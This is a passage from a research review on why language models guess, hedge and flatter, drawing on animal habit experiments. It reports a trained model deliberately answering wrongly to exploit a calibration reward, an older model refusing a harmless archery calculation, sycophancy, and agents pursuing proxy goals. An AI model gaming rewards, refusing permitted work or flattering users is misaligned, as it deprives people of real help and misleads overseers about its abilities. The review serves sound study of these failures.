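The researchers also tested whether accuracy scores would discourage a developer from using a simple remedy. A model answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. This cut errors in all four models but also lowered accuracy, from 71 to 61 per cent in Gemini 3 Pro, 49 to 42 in GPT-5, 49 to 36 in Grok 4, and 37 to 34 in Claude Opus 4.5, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When errors carried a penalty of one, the remedy improved all four models' scores.

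"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten influential evaluations and finds that even WildBench, the most lenient towards uncertain answers, may favour bluffing. WildBench uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user in a meaningful way, which could describe "I don't know", but 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations.

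These scores may influence a model only through the developer's choices, whereas reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers uses the same scoring to update the weights directly. Developers can resist both pressures, though. OpenAI released the more cautious model despite its slightly lower accuracy.

### Is guessing inevitable?

If current training always produced heavy guessing, leading models should guess at similar rates. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark that the testing firm revised in October 2026, shows large differences instead. Its questions cover business, law, health, science, software engineering and the humanities. The net score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, with no deduction for abstaining. The firm also reports a hallucination rate:

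$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers}+\text{partial answers}+\text{abstentions}}$$

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right. In late 2026 the lowest rate was 4 per cent, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79 per cent, and the highest net score, 67. These figures imply that it gave wrong answers to about 12 per cent of all questions and had a hallucination rate of roughly 57 per cent.

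Fable 5.2 came first despite its much higher hallucination rate because it answered more questions correctly. Its settings had the three best net scores, the lowest of which was 64. A model with a hallucination rate of 4 per cent and a net score no higher than 64 can have answered at most about 66 per cent of the questions correctly. The ranking also depends on the penalty, which is one point per error in the net score. If the penalty were seven points, Fable 5.2 would score lower than a model that never answered, so its performance may be excellent for a quiz but still too risky for the doctor.

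Even a small model can have a low hallucination rate. The very small LFM3-1.7B came next after the two Gemini models at 8 per cent. OpenAI's explanation is that a model with no knowledge of Māori can respond to a question in Māori with "I don't know", whereas a model with some knowledge has to estimate how reliable its answer is. But a model could also achieve a low rate by declining nearly everything, so the rate means little without the model's accuracy.

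When the benchmark began, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored just above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led because it hallucinated less, while models from OpenAI and xAI ranked highly because they knew more. In spring 2026, the lowest hallucination rate on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard was 17 per cent. The later revision removed questions that had become too easy, so the fall to 4 per cent is not a reliable measure of progress.

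Capable models can therefore be built without heavy guessing. The differences between models fit the incentive argument, since developers can choose what they reward, but they do not prove it. The benchmark does not show how developers trained each model, and a model's errors also depend on how well it recognises the limits of its knowledge.

### Does confident wording pay?

A model that decides to answer must also choose how firmly to word the answer. Kalai and colleagues use two extreme cases to show that this is a separate matter. A model that is always wrong but always states zero confidence is perfectly calibrated, even though everything it asserts is false. If the model were always right and still stated zero confidence, it would never hallucinate, but its calibration would be as bad as possible.

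In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested how five reward models score hedged and plain answers. They took right and wrong answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some of them. A good reward model should rank plain right answers first, then hedged right answers, then hedged wrong ones, and plain wrong ones last. All five gave plain wrong answers higher scores than hedged wrong ones. When only the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in picking it fell by an average of 22.6 per cent.

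An earlier study, *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), also found that reward models give higher scores to answers stated with high confidence, regardless of their quality. They may reward plainness more than emphasis. According to the review *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), Zhou and colleagues found that reward models scored plain statements above those with strengthening words, and gave negative rewards to those with weakening words. "The capital is Canberra" would therefore score higher than both "The capital is definitely Canberra" and "I think the capital is Canberra".

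The reweighting formula for RLHF shows how a fixed penalty would affect hedging. Suppose a base model hedges 60 per cent of its wrong replies and 30 per cent of its correct ones. If a hedge reduces the reward by one unit and the optimization pressure $\beta$ is 2, those shares fall to about 17 and 5 per cent. Hedged replies are still more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones, but most wrong replies no longer contain a hedge.

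Released models show a similar pattern. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, once in full and once with the main subject removed. For example, a question about the tribe that Geronimo led referred only to "this chief" in the incomplete version. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on only 34 per cent of the incomplete questions. When they did answer these, they were wrong 52 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for the complete questions.

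The models' wording did little to mark their guesses. Across both versions, they hedged 25 per cent of wrong answers and 11 per cent of right ones, so a reader who relied on hedges would do little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong. Only 2 per cent of the wrong answers used emphatic words such as "definitely". Most were plain statements, which the rewards reported by Zhou and colleagues would favour.

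Sadi and colleagues told every model to answer "accurately and concisely", and the request to be concise may have discouraged caveats. Two raters coded the wording by hand and agreed poorly until they reread the definitions and scored it again. The researchers did not trace the models' wording back to their training.

Fein and colleagues reduced the bias inside the reward models. A reward model represents each reply as a long list of numbers, and hedged replies differ from plain ones along a consistent direction. Removing the component along that direction made the reward models score hedged wording higher when they would have picked the wrong answer, while they still scored plain wording higher when they were right. Their average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1 per cent. The same technique could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without reducing agreement with users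 who were right or causing other losses. A preference for confident wording may therefore be easier to remove from a reward model than a preference for agreement, although Fein and colleagues did not train a language model on the corrected rewards.

### Can a reward make stated confidence honest?

A developer could also ask for a number and reward the model for being well calibrated. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, study models that give an answer and a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. The model earns $f(c)$ if the answer is right and $g(c)$ if it is wrong. One reliable scheme uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome:

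$$f(c)=1-(1-c)^2,\qquad g(c)=-c^2$$

If a model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward is highest when it states a confidence of $c=p$, and that reward is $p^2$. At $p=0.3$, honestly stating a confidence of 0.3 gives an expected reward of 0.09, while claiming 0.9 gives −0.27.

This scheme is a weighted average of the penalties at the start of this section. Stating a confidence of $c$ amounts to answering every exam whose threshold $t$ is below $c$ and leaving the others blank. Weighting each threshold's score by $2(1-t)$ and adding up the results gives the two formulas above. Tan and colleagues prove that no scheme of this kind with nonnegative weights gives the model a reason to answer wrongly on purpose.

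A small change to the reward can give the model a reason to answer wrongly on purpose. Suppose the developer doubles the Brier terms to put more weight on calibration, so that a right answer receives $1-2(1-c)^2$ and a wrong one receives $-2c^2$. The best expected reward for an honest attempt is now $p(2p-1)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below one half. At $p=0.3$ it is −0.12, while a deliberately wrong answer with confidence close to zero receives about zero.

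Tan and colleagues observed this when they trained Qwen 2.5, a 3-billion-parameter model, on questions from which they had removed some of the source material. The table gives the model's accuracy under two rewards.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Doubled Brier terms | 53% | 23% | 10% |

The relative loss was greatest on medium and hard questions, where an honest attempt was least likely to be rewarded. Accuracy under the doubled scheme fell almost to zero on a set of difficult mathematics problems but barely changed on an easier set, even for its hard questions, so a model does not always exploit a reward when it could. In some cases the model replied "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. This apparent modesty was a way to get a higher score, and it could replace an answer that the model had a fair chance of getting right.

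Tan and colleagues also varied how heavily the reward penalised overconfidence relative to underconfidence. In the three small models they trained, stated confidence generally shifted in the direction the reward favoured. The exception was Qwen 3 on the difficult mathematics set, where many replies had the wrong format. On the easier mathematics set, the standard Brier scheme and a more cautious one both produced good calibration in Qwen 2.5. But caution sometimes reduced accuracy. On easy questions from the difficult set, the most cautious scheme lowered Qwen 2.5's accuracy from 53 to 33 per cent.

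Rewarding only correctness produced the most overconfidence, even though the model's stated confidence did not affect the reward. Overconfidence can therefore persist without raising the reward, because the reward does not penalize it. By contrast, the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested give higher scores to confident wording.

### When do caveats pay?

Some graders reward caution. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that describes images, before and after preference training on an AI judge's choices. On three tests for invented details, the trained model used "seems to be" and its variants 4.1 times as often as before, "likely" 2.6 times as often and "possibly" 1.2 times as often. The share of replies with at least one hedge also rose. The researchers attribute this to the judge's stylistic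 preferences. A judge that looks for errors may well favour hedges, because "this appears to be a dog" is harder to mark as false than "this is a dog". However, the counts are not adjusted for length, and longer descriptions would also contain more hedges.

Abstaining can also earn full marks. Kalai and colleagues cite a benchmark for social bias in which one question describes a Christian and a Muslim running from an explosion and asks who probably planted the bomb. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A developer who used both this benchmark and an ordinary quiz would reward abstaining on the first and guessing on the second.

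Safety training can reward refusals in a similar way. Suppose a helpful answer to a harmless request earns one point, an answer to a dangerous request loses nine, and a refusal earns nothing. By the same formula as before, the model should answer only if it is more than 90 per cent sure that the request is harmless. If the grader checks only for harm and gives every refusal full marks, refusing is always the safest choice. Researchers call it over-refusal when a model turns down requests it could safely answer. To measure it, they need harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, because refusing a truly dangerous request is not a mistake.

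Commercial models have shown this fault recently. In *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (March 2026), OpenAI reported complaints that the previous version refused questions it could have answered safely and sometimes sounded overcautious or preachy. In one example, when a user wanted help with trajectory calculations for very long-distance archery, the older model first explained at length that it could not help anyone hit a real target, and offered fictional numbers instead. The newer one agreed at once and asked for the arrow's weight and the bow's strength. OpenAI says the update greatly reduced unnecessary refusals, but gives no rate for either version and does not say which part of training caused the caution.

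In the company's own tests, the same update reduced hallucinations on questions about medicine, law and finance by 26.8 per cent with web access and 19.7 per cent without it. So fewer caveats need not mean more errors, at least when the caveats were about safety and had little to do with whether the answer was true.

Caveats may also fail to adapt to the reader. Sadi and colleagues asked 50 harmless safety-related questions, such as why nobody should mix bleach and ammonia. They asked each one anonymously, as a patient, as a physician and as a pharmacology researcher. Claiming expertise did not reduce the number of safety caveats. This is consistent with the topic triggering the warning, largely regardless of whether the reader needs it. But the answer to the bleach question is mostly a warning, and a physician needs it too. The raters recorded only whether a caveat was present, not whether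 it was useful.

The evidence on caveats is weaker than the evidence on agreement or guessing. The clearest training result comes from an image model. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor the expertise test measures how often current models add caveats their readers do not need.

### How can one model be both overconfident and overcautious?

OpenAI meant its update to remove both "caveats" and "overly declarative phrasing", so it evidently saw both faults in the same model. They can coexist because a policy assigns probabilities separately for each input, and different graders may score different kinds of prompt.

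Suppose a base model hedges 30 per cent of its replies to both trivia and health questions, and $\beta$ is again 2. On trivia, a reward model subtracts one unit for a hedge, and the share of hedged replies falls to about 5 per cent. On health questions, a safety grader adds one unit for a hedge, and the share rises to about 76 per cent. The trained model states doubtful dates without caveats and adds warnings to well-established medical facts.

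A uniform correction would not solve this. If the developer noticed the guesses without caveats and added one unit of reward for hedging on every prompt, hedges would return to 30 per cent of trivia replies but rise to 96 per cent of health replies.

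## Is a persistent behaviour a habit or the pursuit of a goal?

Two models could guess equally often in training for different reasons. The form of a question might trigger an answer directly in one, while the other might work out that a guess is more likely to score than a blank. Both policies persist after release, but the models could react differently once a doctor explains that a wrong dose is worse than none. Psychologists had the same problem telling habit from goal pursuit in rats, whose lever-pressing looks purposeful in either case.

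### How outcome devaluation works

De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe the standard experiment, which Adams and Dickinson developed:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenter makes the pellets unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by giving it a drug that makes it feel sick after eating them.
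3. The rat returns to the lever, which no longer delivers anything. The experimenter counts the presses and compares them with presses for a food that has kept its value.

After moderate training, rats press a lever less once the food it delivers has been devalued. To do this, they must know that pressing produces the food and take its new value into account. After very long training, rats keep pressing for food they no longer want, and researchers infer that the surroundings now trigger the pressing.

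The last step must take place without food. If pellets still arrived, the rat would learn directly that pressing now leads to something unpleasant, and even a pure habit would fade. Withholding food also causes some extinction, but it does so for both foods, so the difference between them shows the effect of devaluation.

### Stored value and planning

The usual computational explanation distinguishes model-free from model-based control. "Model" here means knowledge of what leads to what, and has nothing to do with language models. As *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* explains, a model-free learner keeps a running average of the reward each action has brought. After each reward $r$, it updates the stored value $Q$ of the action $a$ it took:

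$$Q(a)\leftarrow Q(a)+\alpha\,[\,r-Q(a)\,]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far one experience moves the average. A model-based learner instead works out the value of an action when it has to choose:

$$V(a)=\sum_{o}P(o\mid a)\,u(o)$$

A goal-directed agent multiplies the probability of each outcome $o$ by its current value, $u(o)$, and adds up the results. This takes more computation than acting from habit, but a change in $u(o)$ affects the agent's next choice.

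Suppose pressing the lever produces a pellet 80 per cent of the time and a pellet is worth 1. The rat could groom itself instead, which is worth 0.1. Illness then reduces a pellet's worth to −0.5.

| | Before illness | After illness, before any new press |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing, stored value | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Pressing, worked-out value | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.4 |
| Grooming | 0.1 | 0.1 |

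The model-based learner grooms, while the model-free learner keeps pressing. With a learning rate of 0.1, the model-free learner's stored value for pressing would drop below its value for grooming after about nine presses if the lever still delivered pellets, so a long test with food would make the two learners look alike. Without food it would take 20 presses, whether or not the rat had been ill. In a language model with frozen weights, the learning rate is zero, so a stored value would never fall.

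*Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (Gillan, Otto and colleagues, 2015) tested whether the two descriptions match in people. Ninety participants repeatedly chose between two images. Each image led to its usual box 70 per cent of the time and to the other box 30 per cent, and the boxes sometimes held a coin. If an image leads to its less usual box and that box holds a coin, a planner tends to switch images, because the other image leads to that box more often. A model-free learner repeats the choice that came before the coin.

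Participants played one such game for gold coins and another for silver. The researchers then announced that the container for one colour was full, so further coins of that colour were worth nothing, although each choice still cost a cent. People whose earlier choices showed more planning were better at holding back when the coins were worthless, but the strength of their model-free learning made no detectable difference. Continued responding was therefore linked more to weak planning than to strong stored values. Gillan and colleagues point out that the devaluation test alone cannot separate these two causes.

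### Three objections

A habit may not need a stored value at all. Miller and colleagues proposed a model of "habits without value", in which an action becomes more likely simply because the animal has performed it before. A simple version of the rule is

$$H(a)\leftarrow H(a)+\alpha\,[\,1-H(a)\,]$$

for the action taken, with the strength of the alternatives shrinking towards zero. Reward does not appear in it. The idea is old: *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* traces it to Thorndike's "law of exercise", a lesser-known companion to the law that rewarded actions become more frequent.

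In seven datasets covering 594 people, Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, found support for a slow habit process that ignores outcomes. Most participants learned by trial and error which of three keys went with each picture. With few pictures to remember, they avoided mistakes they had already made. With six pictures, in four of the five datasets with that many, their errors no longer reflected which mistakes had earned negative feedback. A mixture of the habit process and short-lived working memory fitted the choices best. In simulations, the habit process performed at chance by itself. When working memory led to good choices, the habit process repeated them, producing a policy that looked as if it had been learned from reward. Collins does not rule out a further process that learns from reward.

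In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) identified a possible mechanism for habits in mice. Dopamine in one brain region tracked how unexpected an action was after a given sound, regardless of the reward. Stimulating dopamine release there made mice more likely to repeat the action. Dopamine in another region carried the familiar signal for unexpected reward.

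This objection matters for language models because some of their training also lacks a reward. In the simplest case, where each response has its own adjustable score, one step of supervised fine-tuning raises the score of the example response $y$ in proportion to $1-\pi(y\mid x)$, much like the repetition rule. Basic reinforcement learning multiplies the same quantity by the reward:

$$\Delta_{\text{imitation}}\propto 1-\pi(y\mid x),\qquad \Delta_{\text{reinforcement}}\propto r(x,y)\,[\,1-\pi(y\mid x)\,]$$

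Several models in the sycophancy studies already gave in to users after supervised fine-tuning. Their developers may have chosen the training examples for quality, but the updates used only the fact that a response appeared in the data.

The second objection is that longer training does not reliably produce habits in people. Before 2018, only one published experiment, by Tricomi and colleagues, had shown that it could. People who had practised for three days kept pressing keys for a snack they had just eaten their fill of, while those who had practised for one day pressed less. De Wit and colleagues failed to produce such an effect in five experiments, two of which were attempts to replicate the original. In one of the others, 74 students pressed pedals to avoid mild shocks to their wrists. Some had 6 practice trials and others had 99. The experimenters then disconnected one of the electrodes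 and told the participants so. Longer practice did not make them more likely to press the unnecessary pedal. People may still form habits, since 99 trials are few compared with years of driving to work, but long training presumably doesn't guarantee a habit in models either.

A planner can also fail the test because of a mistaken belief. A rat that fell ill in its cage may treat the chamber with the lever as a separate situation and expect the pellets there to be as good as ever. Pressing the lever is then a sensible plan. De Wit and colleagues checked for a similar problem by asking participants afterwards whether they had believed that the shocks would stop. A language model could likewise ignore the doctor's warning because it takes the conversation for an exam, where guessing carries no penalty.

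A persistent behaviour may also be partly habit and partly the pursuit of a goal, since both can influence the same choice. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (Wagner, Frölich and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 60 people practised a sequence of key presses that occasionally offered a choice of two keys. Participants relied on the habit when the practised key brought the larger reward, and held it back when the other key did.

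### Three hypotheses about a trained model

Suppose that training has taught a model to praise the drafts people show it. At least three kinds of policy could produce this behaviour.

- **Cue-triggered response.** Some feature of the input, such as the words "my draft", makes praise likely. The policy does not take account of what the praise achieves.
- **Proxy goal.** The model chooses replies that achieve something which coincided with high reward in training, such as leaving the user pleased.
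- **Reward-seeking.** The model chooses the reply that it believes its grader will score highly, and it believes that graders like praise.

All three can earn the same scores in training. The table shows how they should differ after a change, provided the model understands and believes what it reads.

| Change | Cue-triggered response | Proxy goal: a pleased user | Reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
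| **Outcome:** the user says that only criticism would please them | Praise continues | Criticism | Criticism only if the model expects the grader to reward it |
| **Task:** the user wants a neutral summary of a report | Praise disappears, unless the request contains the cue | Other ways of pleasing, such as leaving out unwelcome findings | Whatever the model thinks graders of summaries reward |
| **Believed grader:** the model reads that a strict fact-checker will score the reply | Praise continues | Little change, since the user is the same | Accuracy replaces praise |

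If a model learns something new about the grader while the user and the task stay the same, its behaviour should change only if it is seeking reward. A proxy goal is easiest to recognise when the model finds a new way to reach the same result, because a habit is a fixed response to an old cue and would not produce a new method.

The predictions are less clear-cut in practice because the model may have learned a response to the text that announces a change. If training included many prompts containing "errors lose marks", a model could learn to answer "I don't know" to those words without weighing the consequences. A change of behaviour after such a message therefore does not prove that the model was pursuing a goal. A better test would describe the stakes in an unfamiliar way, or require an action that never earned reward in similar conversations. Unchanged behaviour is also hard to interpret,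 because the model may be unable to do anything else.

### Agents that pursued the wrong thing

The clearest early demonstrations of behaviour that fits a proxy goal come from game-playing agents much simpler than current language models. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that kept running to the right-hand end of each level after the coin had been moved from there. The reward was correct, since the coin earned 10 points and everything else earned nothing. The agent could still dodge enemies and jump obstacles, but it used these skills to get to the wrong place. This combination of intact skill and a wrong apparent goal is called goal misgeneralization. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

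It is harder to establish whether "go right" was a goal. Langosco and colleagues call a policy goal-directed if its behaviour is more probable for agents that maximise some reward than for arbitrary policies. In a small grid world, a policy that reliably headed for the goal's old location had a 99.99 per cent probability of being goal-directed, compared with about 7 per cent for one that had memorised a single route and got lost elsewhere. The calculation depends on which goals the researcher considers possible, and it becomes impractical in larger settings.

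A goal in this sense is a compact description of behaviour, and a large collection of responses to cues could fit that description too. In another of the games, the agent's behaviour looked more like a reaction to the sight of keys than a plan for obtaining them. The agent needed keys to open chests, and it trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it could never use. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach keys it already owned, which were displayed in a corner of the screen.

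*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert partner often showed the way. The researchers then substituted a partner that always took a wrong order. The agent followed it, was penalised repeatedly, and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. Its input included the reward it had just received, so it could have detected the problem.

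The agent kept following its partner, which is evidence against reward-seeking, or at least against a competent form of it. Following the partner had always worked in training, so the agent may never have needed to learn what a negative number in its input implied. Following could have been a goal or a response to seeing the partner. Shah and colleagues' definition covers both cases, because it requires only that the agent be capable of the intended task and behave as if it were performing another, not that it represent a goal internally or desire to pursue one.

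### When does training rule out the wrong goal?

The 2 per cent result raises the question of how often the intended goal and the proxy must conflict during training. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) answer it with two theorems in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a game level "distinguishing" if pursuing the proxy there can make the agent lose a substantial amount of the intended reward.

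Suppose that the reward in each level ranges from 0 to 1 and that a share $\alpha$ of training levels is distinguishing. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere can still do perfectly in all the other levels, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. Real training stops short of the best possible average. If training can end with any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, then it can end with one that pursues the proxy. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible, and doesn't establish that it is likely. For example, if users were wrong in one training conversation out of 200, a sycophantic model that always agreed with them would lose at most half a per cent of the available reward.

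The second theorem replaces the average with the worst case. The regret of a policy $\pi$ in level $\ell$ is the reward it misses compared with the best policy for that level:

$$G(\pi;\ell)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\ell)-V(\pi;\ell)$$

Minimax-regret training aims to minimise the policy's largest regret. An adversary selects levels where the current policy has high regret, so if the agent ignores the coin, the adversary presents more levels in which the coin has moved. In the setting the researchers analyse, any policy whose largest regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum also earns an average reward within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible after deployment, for any mix of the same levels.

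Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in three grid worlds. Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels needed about 10 per cent of the levels to be distinguishing in two of the worlds and about 1 per cent in the third. In one of the two worlds that needed 10 per cent, every regret-based method succeeded with 1 per cent. The strongest method combined an adversary that edits levels with an exact calculation of regret, and it remained highly robust when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

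Regret can rarely be calculated exactly outside small games. When the same adversary had to estimate regret from the best score so far, it did worse than ordinary training in the world with keys and chests. The method also requires a trustworthy reward in the rare cases. For example, an adversary could find more conversations with misinformed users, but this would not help if the raters shared the users' misconceptions.

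### Does a language model contain anything like a stored value?

In the coin experiment, Langosco and colleagues could inspect a stored value directly, because they trained the agent with both an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. The critic gave its highest estimates near the wall at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no significant difference to them. The researchers then made the wall passable. An actor following the critic's estimates would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. This one carried on through the wall in all 114 cases, so its behaviour did not match the value estimates used to train it.

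A language model does not need a critic to produce text, but its internal activity may still contain something similar. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for it in Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model. They used 300 artificial conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden criterion, such as including a dash, and receives only +1 or −1 as feedback. In the first paragraph written after the assistant had worked out the criterion, they subtracted the model's average activity before the dash from its average activity after it. The resulting direction in the model's activity is the value axis.

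In unrelated tasks, activity along the same axis was higher when the model judged its answer to a competition mathematics problem to be correct, and it dropped just before the model changed course with a word such as "Wait". When Jiang and colleagues raised this activity artificially, the model was less likely to reconsider and wrote code with fewer comments. Lowering it had the opposite effects.

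The researchers then tested whether training could change the value of a behaviour by training 50 copies of the model, each to pick a particular word from short lists. Before training, the preferred word had the highest value in its list in 21 per cent of trials, which is about chance. After training, it did so in 36 per cent, although the training objective did not refer to the axis. The effect extended to coding. When 20 of these models were asked to use their preferred word in function and variable names, they explained their code less. Models trained to avoid a word explained more when they had to use it.

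So reward can leave a trace that resembles value, but the trace differs from the rat's stored value. Artificially raising the value of a word in the user's list did not make the model choose it more often. The researchers conclude that the axis reflects confidence in how the reply is going, not how desirable an option is. In this respect it is closer to a critic's estimate than to the $Q(a)$ used to select an action.

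The result suggests that trained strategies may persist if a rewarded behaviour makes a model more confident in its reply, and so less likely to stop and correct itself. Jiang and colleagues did not test this with flattery or guessing. They also did not devalue a preferred word, for example by telling the model that choosing it now loses points, to see whether the word's value would fall. They mainly studied one small model, and other ways of constructing the axis might give different results.

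### Why model-free training need not produce habits

Most reinforcement learning for language models is model-free, meaning that the algorithm adjusts the weights using the scores of sampled replies and does not learn a separate model of the environment. The term describes how the weights change during training, not what the trained network computes when it processes a prompt, so model-free training does not imply that the resulting policy is a set of habits.

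Suppose a model is 30 per cent sure of each answer, a correct answer earns one point, and every training prompt states the penalty for an error. The penalty is zero in half the prompts and nine points in the other half. A policy that always answers averages −2.85 points per question, one that always abstains gets zero, and one that answers only when the penalty is zero averages 0.15. Model-free training therefore favours the policy that responds to the current penalty. If the penalty were zero in every training prompt, always answering would score just as well, and the rewards would not favour the more flexible policy.

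If training used only two penalties, the model might have learned just two responses to two phrases. With a wide range of penalties, outcomes and wordings, a general calculation would work better than memorised responses. Whether a policy becomes habitual therefore depends partly on what varied in training. It also depends on the network's capacity and on any reasoning the model writes before answering, since it can work through the consequences of a reply in text.

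A habit can also be learned by copying a planner. *Dopamine role in learning and action inference* proposes that the brain's habit system learns by imitating the goal-directed system. Something similar could happen when developers fine-tune a small model on a larger model's answers. The larger model may have weighed the situation before agreeing with a user, while the smaller one learns only to agree when it sees a similar message.

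### A devaluation experiment for AI agents

Schulz and Scheuber outline a version of the rat experiment for an AI agent. They want to know whether compulsive behaviour in people comes from overly strong habits or from weak goal-directed control, but the design would also work for testing a trained strategy such as guessing. They note that GPT-3, an early language model, showed signs of planning in a choice task presented as text, so a language-model agent could in principle pass a devaluation test.

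The agent first earns rewards for particular responses to particular cues. One copy trains briefly and an identical copy for much longer. The experimenter then makes an outcome worthless, either by telling the agent that it is now worthless or by setting the outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase without comment. That phase would have to leave out the trained response, or the agent could unlearn it. The final test gives no feedback, for the same reason that the rat gets no food.

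If the agent keeps responding, three further results would help explain why. If the cause is excess habit, only the copy with long training should persist, it should still know which response earns which outcome, and silencing the internal pathway from cue to response should make it sensitive to the outcome again. If the cause is weak goal-directed control, the agent should persist after both brief and long training, have poor knowledge of the outcomes, and remain insensitive to the outcome when the experimenter silences the pathway.

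Unlike a rat, a language model may have read about habits, so it could persist in a behaviour after long training because texts describe people doing so. Schulz and Scheuber therefore propose a control in which an untrained copy only reads the training history. If that copy behaves the same way, the behaviour is not evidence that training created a habit. They put most weight on the silencing test, because it changes the network while the text stays the same. The test requires researchers to find separate habitual and goal-directed components, which a language model may not have.

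The design would also need a condition to detect reward-seeking. An agent that stops responding after hearing that an outcome is worthless might care about the outcome, or might expect its grader to have changed the scoring. To tell these apart, the experimenter would need to change the outcome's worth to the user while telling the agent that the scoring is the same, and then change the scoring while telling the agent that the outcome's worth to the user is the same.

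## Do models change course when told that the task or the stakes have changed?

The simplest way to run a devaluation test on a language model is to tell it that conditions have changed and see what it does. Suppose the doctor's model keeps guessing after reading that a wrong dose could kill. Guessing may be a habit that the form of the question triggers. Or the model may have disbelieved the warning, understood it but failed to work out what it implies, or weighed the risk correctly but overestimated its own accuracy. Each of these could produce the same wrong doses, so counting wrong doses cannot identify the cause.

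### Raising the price of an error

Mohamadi and colleagues tested whether 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, would guess less when errors were penalised more heavily. The models answered school arithmetic problems, medical exam questions and graduate-level science questions, always with "I don't know" as an option. In one condition, the prompt did not mention scoring. In four others, a right answer earned one point, "I don't know" earned nothing, and an error lost 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. The researchers asked the models to maximise their expected score, so a model should have answered only when it was more than 50, 83, 96 or 99 per cent sure, respectively.

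The penalties barely changed the models' behaviour on two of the three sets. Abstention on the arithmetic problems stayed close to zero. On the medical questions, no model abstained in about 70,000 replies, although 6 to 36 per cent of the answers were wrong. With an error rate of 6 per cent and a penalty of 100, a model that always answers loses about five points per question on average, while one that always abstains loses nothing.

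On the science questions, some models abstained more often when the penalty was larger. GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 5 per cent with no penalty to 21 per cent with the largest, and DeepSeek-V3's rose from 2 to 11 per cent. These rates were still far too low, because the models got only 24 to 74 per cent of these questions right and the threshold for answering was 99 per cent. But if the models were answering purely out of habit, the difficulty of the questions would not matter. They may have answered the easier questions because they were confident in their answers, in which case their confidence is partly at fault.

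Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that prompts cannot override training that rewards any answer over none. This is an inference, since they did not compare differently trained versions of these 11 models. One of their transcripts shows that a model can recognise the stakes and answer anyway. With a penalty of five, DeepSeek-V3 had to add up two people's salaries after a rise, but the question gave the size of only one person's rise. The model identified the missing figure, wrote that "I don't know" was the safest reply, and then answered 99,076.92. The researchers count this as an error, but it is the right total if both salaries rose by 40 per cent, so the model may have used a reasonable reading of an unclear question.

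Results for newer models are mixed. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that several frontier models almost never abstained, even when extreme penalties made frequent abstention the best strategy. Their stated confidence did not change with the penalties either. However, *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that the four frontier models in a test by Kalai and colleagues did abstain more as the stated threshold rose. At thresholds of 75 and 90 per cent, they still scored worse than a model that never answers.

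A model can also be too cautious under a stated rule. Moon cites a study by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o declined to answer 47 per cent of questions at a threshold of only 10 per cent. The same model never declined to answer the medical questions under a penalty of 100, so its behaviour evidently depends on much more than the stakes.

### Is the fault in the confidence or in the decision?

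Moon tried to separate these in small open models. The main test covered 12 checkpoints from three training stages of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Moon gave a threshold in the prompt and offered partial credit equal to that threshold for abstaining. Some prompts also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the percentage of 500 short factual questions on which the models abstained.

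| Model | Rule only, threshold 50% | Rule only, threshold 90% | With added line, threshold 50% | With added line, threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the 12 checkpoints | 24 | 19 | 93 | 92 |
| OLMo 3 7B, released version | 80 | 68 | 97 | 98 |
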